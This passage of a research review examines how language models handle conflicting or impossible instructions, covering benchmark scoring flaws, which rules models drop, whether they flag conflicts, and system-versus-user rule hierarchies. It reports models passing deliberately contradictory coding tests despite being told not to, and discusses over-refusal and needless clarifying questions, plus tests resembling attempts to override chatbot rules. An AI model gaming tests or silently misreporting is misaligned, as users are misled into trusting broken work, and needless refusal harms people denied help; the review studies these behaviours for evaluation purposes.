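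This also affected a combined score. Vasileva ranked the models by the geometric mean of the two rates, √(rate per constraint × rate per prompt), which favours models that do similarly well on both. Gemini ranked 11th by the rate per constraint but 4th by the combined score. The rise came from missing tags, as Vasileva acknowledges, not from a better balance of abilities.

A second audit, of the final benchmark with 36 kinds of constraint, found more mistakes. One program misread answers to logic puzzles that contained several blocks of JSON, which produced 1,051 false failures. Correcting it would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on these puzzles from 15% to 59%. Vasileva fixed this error before the final analysis but did not fix the program that reads ordered lists, which had wrongly failed about 27% of the near misses in a sample.

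Scoring can also err the other way, by passing an answer that doesn't do what the rule's author intended. One rule required seven sentences whose word counts form a palindrome, so that the first sentence is as long as the last, the second as long as the sixth, and the third as long as the fifth. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted sentences, counted their words and revised them. Its final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs were off by one word and the answer failed. Llama 3.1 405B passed because it wrote four sentences and then repeated the first three in reverse order, which made the counts match.

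The program judged both answers correctly, since the rule didn't forbid repetition. But a compliance rate would rank Llama's answer higher, although a reader would probably learn more from Claude's. Copying accounted for 19.4% of all passes on this rule and 83.3% of Llama's. Shortcuts were even more common with a rule requiring a certain number of code blocks, where 82.4% of the passing answers contained empty ones.

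Adding a quality score only partly solves this. Under a gate, Llama's repetitive answer would get a low score, but Claude's would still get zero. In a contest, Claude's answer would lose automatically. With separate scores, a tester would at least see that Claude's answer missed the rule by one word in two places and that Llama's repeated itself. In a real application, the remedy is to add the missing condition to the rule, for instance that all sentences must differ or that code blocks must contain working code.

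### A protocol for measuring the trade-off

The following protocol would separate these errors from any loss of usefulness caused by the constraints. A developer could run it on 200 real requests from the application, under the application's own rules. With 200 requests, a compliance rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

1. Separate feasible prompts from infeasible ones. Count a prompt as feasible only if someone has written an answer that satisfies all its rules, and as infeasible only if the rules provably conflict, such as a total of 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each. Prompts that fit neither description should stay out of the main results until someone resolves them.

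2. Collect four answers to each feasible prompt from the same model: a free answer as the control, a second free answer to a lightly reworded request, an answer with the constraints in the prompt, and a two-pass rewrite of the first free answer. If the rewriting prompt asks for a comprehensive answer, the other prompts should too. The token limit should also be the same throughout. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth to second place in Vasileva's ranking when its limit rose from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

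3. Check compliance on exactly the text that the user or the next program will receive. Then read about 50 failures and 50 passes by hand. The failures may reveal mistakes in the program, and the passes may reveal empty code blocks or copied sentences.

4. Have a judge rate all the answers separately and in pairs, using the same criteria and without seeing the constraints. The order within each pair should be random. Some pairs should consist of the two free answers, which shows how far apart the judge places answers that differ only by chance.

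5. Use the second free answer to measure chance loss, and subtract it from the loss with constraints. This matters most when a test keeps only the tasks that a model has already solved, as SustainScore does.

6. Count the surviving claims. List the factual claims in the first free answer and check how many appear in the constrained answer and in the second free answer. If the second free answer contains 65% of them and the constrained answer 50%, the loss linked to the constraints is 15 points rather than 50. Repeating the count in the other direction gives the constrained answer credit for useful points that the free answer lacked.

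7. Have people who know the subject rate a sample. One group should see single answers and another should see pairs, so that their ratings also test for contrast. They should check correctness as well as coverage, because a model judge may miss a confident mistake.

The results should include C and Q separately, along with a joint score that the developer chose before seeing the data. The difference in quality between the free and constrained answers is the observed loss, and the compliant two-pass rewrites give a lower bound on how much of that loss was avoidable. The results should also include extra model calls and waiting time, since a developer may prefer a slightly worse answer that arrives twice as fast.

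Infeasible prompts need separate results because no model can satisfy all their constraints. In Vasileva's test, the models satisfied 42.8% of individual constraints on feasible prompts and 28.2% on infeasible ones. Pooling the two would lower the rate to 40.6% only because the test included impossible requests. A gate that requires every constraint to be met would score every answer to an infeasible prompt as zero, so it is more useful to record which constraints the model kept, how good the content was, and whether the answer mentioned the conflict.

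## Which constraint a model drops when not all can be met

A model asked for boiler advice that contains the word "telephone" but not the letter "e" must break at least one of the two rules. No compliant answer exists, so researchers can't measure how much helpfulness is lost by complying. They can still record which rule the model breaks, but there is only weak evidence that this reveals the model's priorities.

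### Infeasible and merely hard sets

Ren and colleagues (May 2026) used a model to remove contradictory prompts from their training data, so they had to separate impossible prompts from difficult ones. They told the model to treat a set of rules as conflicting only if it contains a provable contradiction. If any possible answer satisfies every rule, the set is feasible, however hard that answer is to write. The table gives examples from the instructions.

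| Rules | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All text in lowercase, and a second paragraph that begins with "Agreement" | conflict |
| No punctuation, and commas between three names | conflict |
| One sentence, and three paragraphs | conflict |
| Two sentences in the passive voice and a formal tone, exactly 30 words in total | no conflict |
| A book review of at most 100 words with three plot points and their effects, an analysis of two characters, and a fixed opening and ending | no conflict |

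The book review is feasible, but even the best version would probably be thin, so its rules have a high necessary cost.

The filter's instructions allow a verdict of conflict only when at least one pair of rules is mutually exclusive, which leaves out sets that are impossible even though every pair is compatible. For example, a response can't have exactly 50 words, six sentences, and at least ten words in each sentence, but it can satisfy any two of these rules. Vasileva's program for composing prompts checks for this kind of arithmetic conflict.

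The filter's verdicts matched human labels on about 80% of 400 examples, but it still helped. Qwen2.5-7B trained without the filter scored 6 points lower on CFBench than when trained with it, and lower than the untrained model. The filter removes contradictory instructions as well as ones that are invalid for other reasons, so contradictions may not account for the whole difference.

Some contradictions are much easier to notice than others. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark for instructions of different rank, uses instructions that directly contradict each other, such as to answer in English and to answer in French. Noticing the conflict in the 50-word example takes arithmetic, so a model that breaks a rule there may not have worked out that the rules can't all be met.

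### The impossible prompts

Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation (August 2026), tested all 15 models on 444 prompts that she classes as provably impossible, along with feasible ones. On the feasible prompts, each added rule lowered the compliance rate per rule to about 92% of its previous level. Failures on different rules were nearly independent, so the share of prompts with every rule satisfied fell much faster. It dropped below half at seven rules for the best model, GPT-5.5, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15.

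She designed 19 kinds of impossible prompt, each with three topics. Some contain a direct contradiction, such as requiring the word "telephone" but forbidding the letter "e". Others are impossible only because of the values chosen, such as asking for three sentences whose first letters spell a five-letter word. In a few, she hid a contradiction among other rules to test whether this changed the outcome.

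These designs account for only 57 prompts. By Vasileva's count, another 389 contain many rules that can't all be met at once, which brings the total to 446 instead of 444. The number of checks she reports works out to about eight rules per prompt on average.

Every answer to an impossible prompt broke at least one rule. For the main conflicts, the table shows how often the models followed each conflicting rule, and how often they followed the same kind of rule when it was the only one in a feasible prompt.

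| Rule kept more often | Survived | Alone | Rule dropped more often | Survived | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 73–100% | 98% | Avoid a letter | 0–7% | 47% |
| Use no digits | 84–91% | 99% | Include integers with a given sum | 0% | 49% |
| | | | Include a number of distinct numbers | 0% | 52% |
| | | | Include correct equations | 4% | 88% |
| Alternate short and long sentences | 56% | 87% | Make sentences steadily longer or shorter | 7% | 52% |
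| | | | Make each sentence longer than the previous two combined | 0% | 64% |

Vasileva finds three regularities in these results. Models keep a concrete requirement to include certain words and drop an abstract ban on a letter. They keep a ban on digits and drop requirements to include numbers. They also follow patterns that resemble natural prose, where sentence lengths vary anyway, for longer than they follow artificial ones.

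She calls these regularities deterministic, which is too strong, because many answers broke both of the conflicting rules. In the weakest case for required words, 73% of answers included them and none avoided the letter, so 27% did neither. When one rule called for alternating sentence lengths and the other for steadily changing ones, the shares of answers that followed each rule add up to only 63%, so at least 37% followed neither.

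Some of the contradictory rules can also be satisfied together. For example, a two-sentence answer with a short sentence followed by a long one meets both the rule that sentences alternate in length and the rule that they get steadily longer. The paper lists six answers that did this, although it reports that no answer passed an impossible prompt in full. Such a pair of rules is feasible by the standard of Ren and colleagues.

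The loophole in the rules about numbers may matter more. The ban on digits includes the instruction "Write numbers as words", and the rules about sums and equations require integers but not digits. A model that writes "two, three and five" has therefore arguably obeyed both the ban and a rule requiring three integers that add up to ten. The checking program finds no digits and records that the model dropped the required sum. This objection doesn't apply to the rule about distinct numbers, which explicitly requires digits, yet 0% of answers satisfied that rule.

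### Choosing between two rules and among many

Vasileva argues that when a model has to give up one of two rules, it keeps the one that takes more planning, but that when it has many rules that can't all hold, it drops the ones that are hardest to maintain.

The evidence for the first regime comes from two conflicts between constraints. In one, the model had to put a rabbit, a raccoon, a raven, a rooster, a ram and a robin in the right order without using the letter "r". It gave the correct order in 33% of answers and avoided the letter in 7%. In the other, the last word of each sentence had to be the first word of the next, but no word could appear twice. The model linked the sentences correctly in 62% of answers and avoided repeating words in 2%.

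Vasileva calls the result with the animals a reversal, because on prompts where every rule could be met, the letter ban held up better than the ordering puzzle as she added more rules. She suggests that a model may keep the order because it has already worked it out, and give up the simpler rule instead.

Each case uses three prompts, and Vasileva says that the results need replication. With 15 models, that makes about 45 answers per case, so 33% is about 15 answers and 7% is three. In at least 60% of the answers about the animals, the models followed neither rule, which doesn't suggest that they gave the puzzle high priority. The second case also has a loophole, since a single sentence without repeated words satisfies both rules as worded.

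The preference for required words over a letter ban was more stable. When Vasileva put that contradiction alongside two to six compatible rules, 82–89% of answers included the required words and 0–4% obeyed the letter ban. When one prompt combined a ban on "e", required words, a ban on repeated words and an exact word count, every answer included the required words and none obeyed the letter ban.

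The second regime covers the 389 prompts with many rules. Models obeyed a ban on a single word in 90–100% of answers, obeyed a ban on digits in 56–83%, and included required words in 53–73%. They met exact character counts and exact word counts in at most 7% of answers each. Vasileva calls this triage, which implies that the model chooses which rules to follow.

The results don't require any such decision. The table compares rates on all the impossible prompts with rates on feasible prompts that had at least eight rules. It covers six rules for which the paper gives both.

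| Rule | Feasible prompts | Impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a certain word | 87.4% | 92.7% |
| Avoid a certain letter | 45.0% | 32.9% |
| Repeat no two-word sequence | 43.7% | 35.0% |
| Make the word count divisible by a given number | 18.3% | 13.8% |
| State the answer's own word count correctly | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| Use an exact number of characters | 4.5% | 1.1% |

The order is almost the same in both columns. A model that failed the difficult rules as usual, without detecting that the rules could not all be met, would produce much the same pattern.

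### Inferring priorities from dropped rules

A model may drop a rule because its training gave the rule little weight, because the rule is hard to track while writing, or because it fails to notice that two rules conflict. The rule's position in the prompt could also matter. Any of these would result in the same broken rule, so knowing how often a model follows each rule isn't enough to identify the cause.

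Sunk costs aren't needed to explain which rule survived in Vasileva's results. The most obvious alternative is that the models kept the easier rule. In every conflict in the first table, the surviving rule was also the one that models followed more often when it was the only rule. The same is true of the two cases behind the supposed reversal. Given one rule at a time, the models solved the ordering puzzle 65% of the time and avoided a forbidden letter 47% of the time. They followed the rule for the chain of sentences 86% of the time and the ban on repeated words 47% of the time.

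The bans on "e" were probably even harder to follow, because "e" is the most common letter in English and the feasible prompts banned moderately common letters. Most models would probably use an "e" somewhere even if the prompt didn't require "telephone", so an "e" in the response is weak evidence of how they resolved the conflict.

Refusals also distort the survival rates. If a model replies that it can't write "telephone" without an "e", the program finds both the required word and the forbidden letter, and records that the model kept the word and dropped the ban. A refusal also passes a ban on digits unless it contains a digit. This could heavily affect the rates for some models, since 443 of GPT-5.2's 493 failures on the letter ban across the benchmark were refusals, compared with none for either Llama 3.1 model.

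A pass-or-fail check also doesn't measure how far an answer departed from a rule. An answer that uses the banned letter "e" only in the required word "telephone" fails, and so does one that uses "e" throughout. Counting violations outside the required words would distinguish the two.

A fair test of which rule a model prioritizes needs rules that are equally easy to follow on their own. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, which tested eight models on 41 pairs of mutually exclusive rules, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. When given only one rule, each model followed it at least 94% of the time on average, so difficulty can explain little of what the models did when the rules conflicted.

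In one experiment, researchers put one rule in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message, then swapped the two. Averaged over both arrangements, between 10% and 96% of answers followed the rule in the system prompt, depending on the model. Whether a rule was followed therefore depended largely on its position and on the model.

As a control, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both rules in the user's message. Gemma-4-31B followed a rule placed in the system prompt 45 percentage points more often than expected from this control, while Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often. Some of the outcome comes from the order of the rules, and without the control a tester might attribute all of it to the system prompt.

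Order matters within a single message too. In *ConInstruct* (2025), models more often satisfied the later of two conflicting constraints. Vasileva found almost no effect of position when she shuffled the rules in prompts whose rules could all be met, but a contradiction may be different, because a later rule can look like a correction of an earlier one. Shuffling also gives little protection against order effects with only three prompts per conflict, because all three will have the same order a quarter of the time. Presenting every prompt in both orders would solve this.

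The prompt can also state which rule matters more. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues worded the system prompt to stress its authority, gpt-oss-20b followed it 27 points more often, but Llama-3.1-8B barely changed. A similar test could add a statement to Vasileva's prompts that the letter ban is essential and the required words are optional. If a model still breaks the ban, either it can't follow the ban or the stated priority doesn't affect it. Testing the ban alone would help show which.

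Finally, researchers could ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the rules conflict and which one matters more. If it doesn't identify the conflict, the rule it breaks is poor evidence of a choice between them. If it ranks the letter ban higher but usually breaks it, it probably can't follow the ban reliably. The model's stated ranking might not match what determines its answers, so this test is useful only alongside the others.

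### Form against accuracy and completeness

Even with perfect controls, these experiments would provide little evidence about helpfulness, because they set one rule of form against another. An essay that includes the word "telephone" is not obviously more useful than one that avoids the letter "e". Testing the trade-off between compliance and usefulness requires conflicts in which following a rule of form makes the answer wrong or incomplete.

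Multiple-choice questions with no correct option can create a conflict between following a required answer format and being accurate. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (October 2026) describes a test in which the model first chooses from a full list of options and must answer exactly as "Answer: [label]". A second condition removes the correct option. If the model still had to use that format, any answer that complied would be wrong.

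The test's original prompt has two versions. One forbids any explanation, while the other asks for reasoning before the label. If researchers use both versions after removing the correct option, a model given the second could explain that no option is right and still end with a label in the required form. A person reading the whole answer would know the label was wrong, but software that reads only the label could not detect the error.

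*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (October 2026) reports that when models chose an option from a list with no correct choice, their average confidence in it ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the model and the dataset. This alone doesn't establish that the models sacrificed accuracy to follow the answer format, because they may have mistaken the wrong option for a correct one.

Adding a "none of the above" option helps to separate the two explanations because it lets the models answer accurately in the required format. They chose it for 93% to 100% of lists whose options were drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, they chose it for 79% to 88% of lists containing the question's own wrong options. Apparently the models could usually detect that no option was correct, but the original format gave them no way to indicate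 this, so changing the format can avoid the loss of accuracy.

On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, however, the models chose "none of the above" for only 7% to 37% of lists. The answer format allowed that correct answer, so the required label can't be the main problem. The models probably failed to recognise that every option was wrong.

Video question-answering models have a similar weakness. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (June 2026), they gave "none of the above" very little probability even when it was correct, and confidently picked a plausible wrong option. Moving "none of the above" to each position in the list didn't remove the problem for Qwen3-VL-8B. The paper attributes the errors to a bias towards choosing a supplied answer. A model that misunderstood the video could make the same errors, so a fair test would use only questions that the model answers correctly without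 options.

The evidence on length rules comes from prompts where a good answer was possible. Most models in *Phare* gave more false information when told to be concise, but the models judging the answers prefer longer ones, which could have exaggerated the effect. *Phare*'s developers checked 50 judgements with the instruction and 50 without, and found three errors in each group. This makes a large bias unlikely, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate one.

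Models can also keep their content by largely ignoring the length instruction. When Hakim asked for brief answers, the large models cut their median length by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, while the small models cut theirs by only 15%. The small models' answers may already have been short, or the models may have followed the instruction less closely. Their accuracy under the brief prompt is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy they lose when they answer briefly.

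Whether a model drops the explicit constraint or the helpful content seems to depend on the prompt and the model's training. Baxi's models usually exceeded the 35-word limit when the prompt also asked for detail, while the Llama model trained on length limits kept to 20 words but gave no handwriting advice. In both cases, it was technically possible to meet all the demands.

A cleaner test would pair a length limit with a conflicting demand for content that a program can check. For example, a landlord could ask for boiler advice in at most 20 words that includes a 30-word gas safety notice word for word. No answer can meet both demands, but models should be able to meet either one easily on its own. Testers could reverse the order of the demands, state which one matters more, and have people grade whatever part of the notice remains in the answer. An answer might shorten the notice to "If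 you smell gas, leave and call the emergency line". This fails the demand for exact wording, but it would help a tenant more than the notice's first 20 words if those end before the instruction to leave.

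## Whether models report a conflict, ask, or comply silently

If a landlord sets a 20-word limit but also requires a 30-word safety notice, a model can point out the conflict, and the landlord can then drop one of the demands. If the model silently picks one instead, the landlord may not notice that it ignored the other.

### Five responses and what they cost

A model can respond in at least five ways when no answer can satisfy all the rules it was given. The drawbacks of each depend on whether a person or a program receives the answer.

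| Response | Example | Cost to a person | Cost to a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent choice | The full notice, in 30 words | May not notice the broken rule | May cut the text off at 20 words |
| Compromise | A shortened notice | Gets altered wording without a warning | May accept the text because its length is right |
| Stated choice | The full notice and a remark that it exceeds the limit | Has an extra sentence to read | May publish the remark with the notice |
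| Question | "Should I keep the limit or the full notice?" | Has to reply and wait | May stop, or treat the question as the answer |
| Refusal | "I can't meet both demands." | Gets no draft | Gets no usable text |

A developer can avoid some of the problems for the program by planning for conflicts. For example, a JSON schema could include a "problem" field that the model fills in only when the rules conflict. The model's remark about the conflict would then stay out of the published text, and the program could alert someone.

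In conversation, asking a question is worthwhile when a wrong guess is likely or would waste a lot of time. If answering a question takes the user one minute and redoing a bad draft takes five, asking saves time on average when the model would guess wrong more than 20% of the time. For a short email, it may be better for the model to write a draft and state the choice it made, because the user can correct the draft as quickly as answer a question. A wrong guess at the start of a task that takes hours wastes much more time.

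### Detecting a conflict and mentioning it

*ConInstruct* tested whether models can detect a conflict and whether they mention one without being asked. Researchers wrote 100 simple requests, such as for an email or a travel plan, and GPT-4o added constraints to each on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that contradicted the existing ones. One email, for instance, had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Human checkers revised ambiguous cases, such as a limit of 150 to 200 words combined with a request to be "brief". This produced 864 prompts with a single conflict, always with the new constraint at the end.

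To test detection, the researchers asked models whether each prompt contained a conflict, and included the 100 conflict-free prompts as a control. They scored the answers with F1:

F1 = 2 × conflicts found / (2 × conflicts found + false alarms + conflicts missed)

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average F1 for identifying contradictory prompts, at 91.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 87.3%. GPT-4o scored 84.9% and Llama-3.1-8B 65.9%. The researchers compare these scores with random guessing, which scores 49.4%, but a model that called every prompt contradictory would score about 66%, so Llama-3.1-8B did no better than that.

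False alarms also lowered the better models' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores on all nine kinds of conflict fit a pattern of finding nearly every conflict but also reporting conflicts in 26 of the 100 conflict-free prompts. Some of those reports may have been reasonable, because a prompt with six or more constraints can contain a tension that the checkers missed.

Models mentioned conflicts much less often when they only had to carry out the request. When the prompt had one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the conflict in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and stating its choice in 9%. Models commented more often when prompts had more conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned them in 32% of its responses to prompts with one or two conflicts and in 64% with five or six. GPT-4o classified the responses, and its labels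 matched human labels in 98% of a sample of 400.

The researchers conclude that models often recognise a conflict but fail to report it. The two tests don't quite establish this, because the detection prompt told the model to look for a conflict. A model writing an email may never compare the two sentence counts. The result for the user is the same either way, but a model that misses the conflict needs to check the rules before it writes, while one that detects it without reporting it needs different training or instructions about what to report.

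Complying silently may also be reasonable when the second constraint looks like a correction, for example when someone asks for five sentences and then decides on ten. This would fit the models' tendency to follow the later constraint, which the researchers found in conflicts over content, keywords and phrases. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* uses prompts that explicitly instruct the model to follow the later of two conflicting instructions with equal priority. This rule works less well in a long prompt that several people have edited, because the last instruction may not reflect anyone's latest decision.

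### The price of asking more often

A developer can tell a model to check for conflicts and ask about them. *ConInstruct* added such an instruction to prompts with one conflict and to prompts with none. The table shows how often four models asked for clarification.

| Model | One conflict, no added instruction | One conflict, told to check | No conflict, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
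| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

None of the models asked needless questions about conflict-free prompts without the instruction. With it, needless questions could easily outnumber useful ones, because most real prompts probably contain no contradiction. If 50 of 1,000 prompts contained one, GPT-4o would ask for clarification on about 48 of them and about 380 of the other 950, so 89% of its questions would be needless. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku would ask about 209 needless questions and 42 useful ones.

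These rates may be higher than in everyday use, since the test prompts averaged 139 words and contained at least six constraints each. A developer could also reduce the harm from false alarms by telling the model to answer first and then briefly note any conflict. The user would then have to read an extra sentence instead of waiting longer for an answer. The researchers tested only the instruction to ask, and the four models date from 2024.

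### Conflicts between a developer and a user

When one rule comes from the developer and the other from the user, a model may not need to ask which matters more. Chatbot developers usually put their rules in the system prompt and expect them to take precedence. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models from 2024 follow this order. It combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules, such as writing at least 300 words and writing fewer than 50, or using all capitals and using all lowercase. Each rule appeared in the system prompt half the time, with its opposite in the user's message.

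The models followed a single rule in about 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. They were much less consistent when the rules conflicted. The table shows how often each model mentioned the conflict and how often it followed the system rule. The rates for all answers come from the shorter version of the prompts.

| Model | Mentioned the conflict | System rule followed, all answers | System rule followed, conflict mentioned | Neither rule followed, conflict mentioned |
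|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 10.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 6.8% | 20.4% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20.3% | 14.2% | 30.7% | 31.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7% | 20.3% | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.2% | 42.7% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 47.0% | 47.9% | 51.4% |

Geng and colleagues point out that a model may mention the conflict and still follow the wrong rule. No model followed the system rule in more than half of the answers that mentioned a conflict. The two Llama models and Claude followed it at least twice as often in those answers as they did overall, while the two GPT models followed it about as often in both. Qwen never followed it in those answers, but it mentioned a conflict only 0.1% of the time, and one or two answers are too few to support a conclusion.

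The higher rates don't show that noticing a conflict leads a model to resolve it correctly. Models may mention some kinds of conflict more often, and those may also be the kinds where they usually follow the system rule. Comparing answers within each kind of conflict would help rule this out.

The last column may also include some helpful answers. The researchers removed any remark about the conflict and checked the rest, counting partial solutions as following neither rule. An answer that offered both an English and a French version would therefore count as following neither, although the user could pick one. About half of the GPT models' answers that mentioned a conflict followed neither rule, and it is unclear how many of these were useful compromises.

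More forceful wording helped somewhat. With "You must always follow this constraint" added to the system prompt, the share of answers to the shorter prompts that followed the system rule rose from 47.0% to 63.8% for GPT-4o and from 20.3% to 32.6% for Claude.

### Stricter wording in newer models

In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested the effect of wording on 32 newer model configurations. They work for HiddenLayer, a security company, and many of their tests resemble attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. In one, the system prompt forbids a word and the user asks the model to say it.

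They wrote each system rule at three levels of strictness. The first only states the rule. The second adds clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The third also gives the model a scripted refusal to use when the user asks it to break the rule. The table shows the share of tests passed on the 99 scenarios common to all three levels.

| Model | Plain rule | Stricter wording | Stricter wording and scripted refusal |
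|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8% | 96.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

Stricter wording raised the average by almost 15 points, mostly because models that had often broken the plain rule improved. To pass at the third level, a model had to keep the rule and also give the prescribed refusal, so the lower average there doesn't mean that the strictest prompts made models break the original rule more often. DeepSeek V3.1 may have avoided the forbidden word in most of its answers but declined in its own words. That would matter to a program that looks for the exact refusal, but probably not to a person.

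A model can score high on this test without giving useful answers. The benchmark counts a refusal as a pass when the rule is a prohibition, so a model can obey a ban on a word by declining to answer. In the 99 shared scenarios, the user asks directly for something the developer has forbidden, and a clear refusal may be the best available response. An indirect request is harder to judge. Another test forbids the word "example" and has the user ask for "a couple of examples". The model could supply them under the heading "Cases", so a refusal would needlessly withhold help.

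The newer models also look far more reliable than those in *Control Illusion*, averaging 84.6% across all the tests that set system rules against user requests. Some of the difference is probably progress, but the tests differ too much to measure how much. A refusal can satisfy a ban on a word but not a 300-word minimum.

Numbering the rules by priority is another way to tell a model which one to keep when they conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* uses up to 12 priority levels in its prompts, and frontier models such as GPT-5.4 passed only about 40% of its tasks. The pass rate is low partly because a model must satisfy every applicable rule to pass a task. Tasks in one half of the benchmark have an average of 12.8 such rules, so a model that followed each one 93% of the time, independently of the others, would also pass about 40%. Changing only how the prompt displayed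 the priorities lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%, which is better evidence that models have trouble with the priorities themselves.

### When the checks contradict the task

Programming tasks often have both a written specification and automatic tests that check whether the code works. The tests stand in for what the user wants, much as a word count or a keyword check does in writing. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests so that correct code fails them. One version alters a single expected result, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. Any model that passes has therefore violated the specification.

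The prompts in the main experiments told models to prioritize the specification, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of tasks from real software projects with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of simpler, self-contained problems with one altered result.

The 54% is the more reliable figure for the software projects. When only one result has changed, a model might take the test as clarifying a vague specification, but it can't reasonably do so when two tests require opposite results. The user of such code may see only that every test passed. This is worse than a silent choice between two word limits, because the passing tests make the code look correct.

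On the simpler problems, clear instructions in the prompt reduced GPT-5's rate of passing contradictory tests from 92% to 1%. The prompt made less difference on the software projects, where the rate was 54% with the stricter prompt and 66% with the looser one.

Zhong and colleagues also let models end the task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory software tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Ending the task early also left models with fewer attempts at passing, but that probably explains only a small part of the drop, since allowing several attempts had raised the average pass rate across models only from 33% to 38%.

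The flag slightly worsened performance on ordinary tasks, but the results suggest that a standard signal for an impossible task can work better than a general request to explain problems. Developers of writing tools could use the proposed "problem" field in the same way, but they would need to test whether the gain carries over from code to text.

### What developers say they want

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that instructions from the company, developers and users have different levels of authority. When they conflict, a model should prioritise "the letter and spirit of higher-authority instructions". Explicit instructions from users and developers override the company's defaults for the tone, depth and format of answers.

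Truthfulness is also a default, but only an explicit instruction can override it. A request for a 20-word answer is not an instruction to give false information, so under these rules a model with too little space should leave out detail rather than make up a short answer. The accuracy losses *Phare* found when models were asked to be brief therefore conflict with the stated aim, at least for OpenAI's own models.

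The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, summarised in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the defaults "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". Another default was to support the different needs of chat and of software that reads the output. These defaults don't specify when a question is necessary. That should depend on the use, because a customer in a chat can reply to a question, but a program that processes 10,000 product descriptions overnight usually can't.

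Reading an instruction too literally can also do harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) says the model should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally.

These documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match it. Training may lag behind a new rule, accidentally teach something contrary to it, or fail to cover unusual cases. In March 2026 the company released tests for its rules and reported broad improvement over time, a small part of which it attributed to judging older models by newer rules.

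Outside researchers have also begun to check whether models follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using other models as judges. Its analysis suggests that the wording of some rules may be faulty, so a mismatch between a rule and a model's behaviour isn't always the model's failure.

### Whether to break a rule of form to stay useful

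Suppose a tenant smells gas and asks for advice in five words, but safe advice seems to need twelve. Most people would want the twelve words. The choice is less obvious for a product description or an essay.

The main argument for following the rule is that the user chose it and may have information the model lacks, such as the size of a shelf label. OpenAI similarly notes, in explaining why it writes detailed rules, that a model rarely has full information about the user's situation or what will happen to its answer.

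Software developers also need predictable output. They will see a regular format error in testing and write code to handle it. But if the model departs from the required format once in 5,000 answers, for what seems a good reason, they may not discover this until after release.

A model that is allowed to make exceptions may make too many. If it already tends to write long answers, as Baxi's models did when the system prompt encouraged detail, it may treat almost every answer as needing more words. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi thinks that a system of ranked instructions works well only if models follow the spirit of each one, but he warns of bad consequences when a highly capable model reasons this way under pressure.

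However, people write rules without foreseeing every case. A developer who asks for a single letter from A to D, for example, probably assumed that one of the options would be right, and wouldn't want a letter if none were.

Following a constraint conflicts with being helpful only when no good answer meets the constraint. Evidence that a constrained answer is worse doesn't by itself justify breaking the constraint, since a second draft might be both compliant and helpful.

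When a model still has a choice, it can reasonably decide by the kind of rule, since the professionals surveyed by Liu and colleagues mostly wanted exact formats but only approximate lengths. In a chat, it could therefore run a few words over a limit when the extra words matter, but follow a required JSON format exactly. If following any rule would make an answer false or dangerous, the model should break the rule and explain why in a sentence, or in an error field if a program reads the output.

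Whoever writes the rule can also remove much of the guesswork by stating an exception. For instance, the landlord could ask for "at most 20 words, not counting the safety notice", so that the model can meet both demands.
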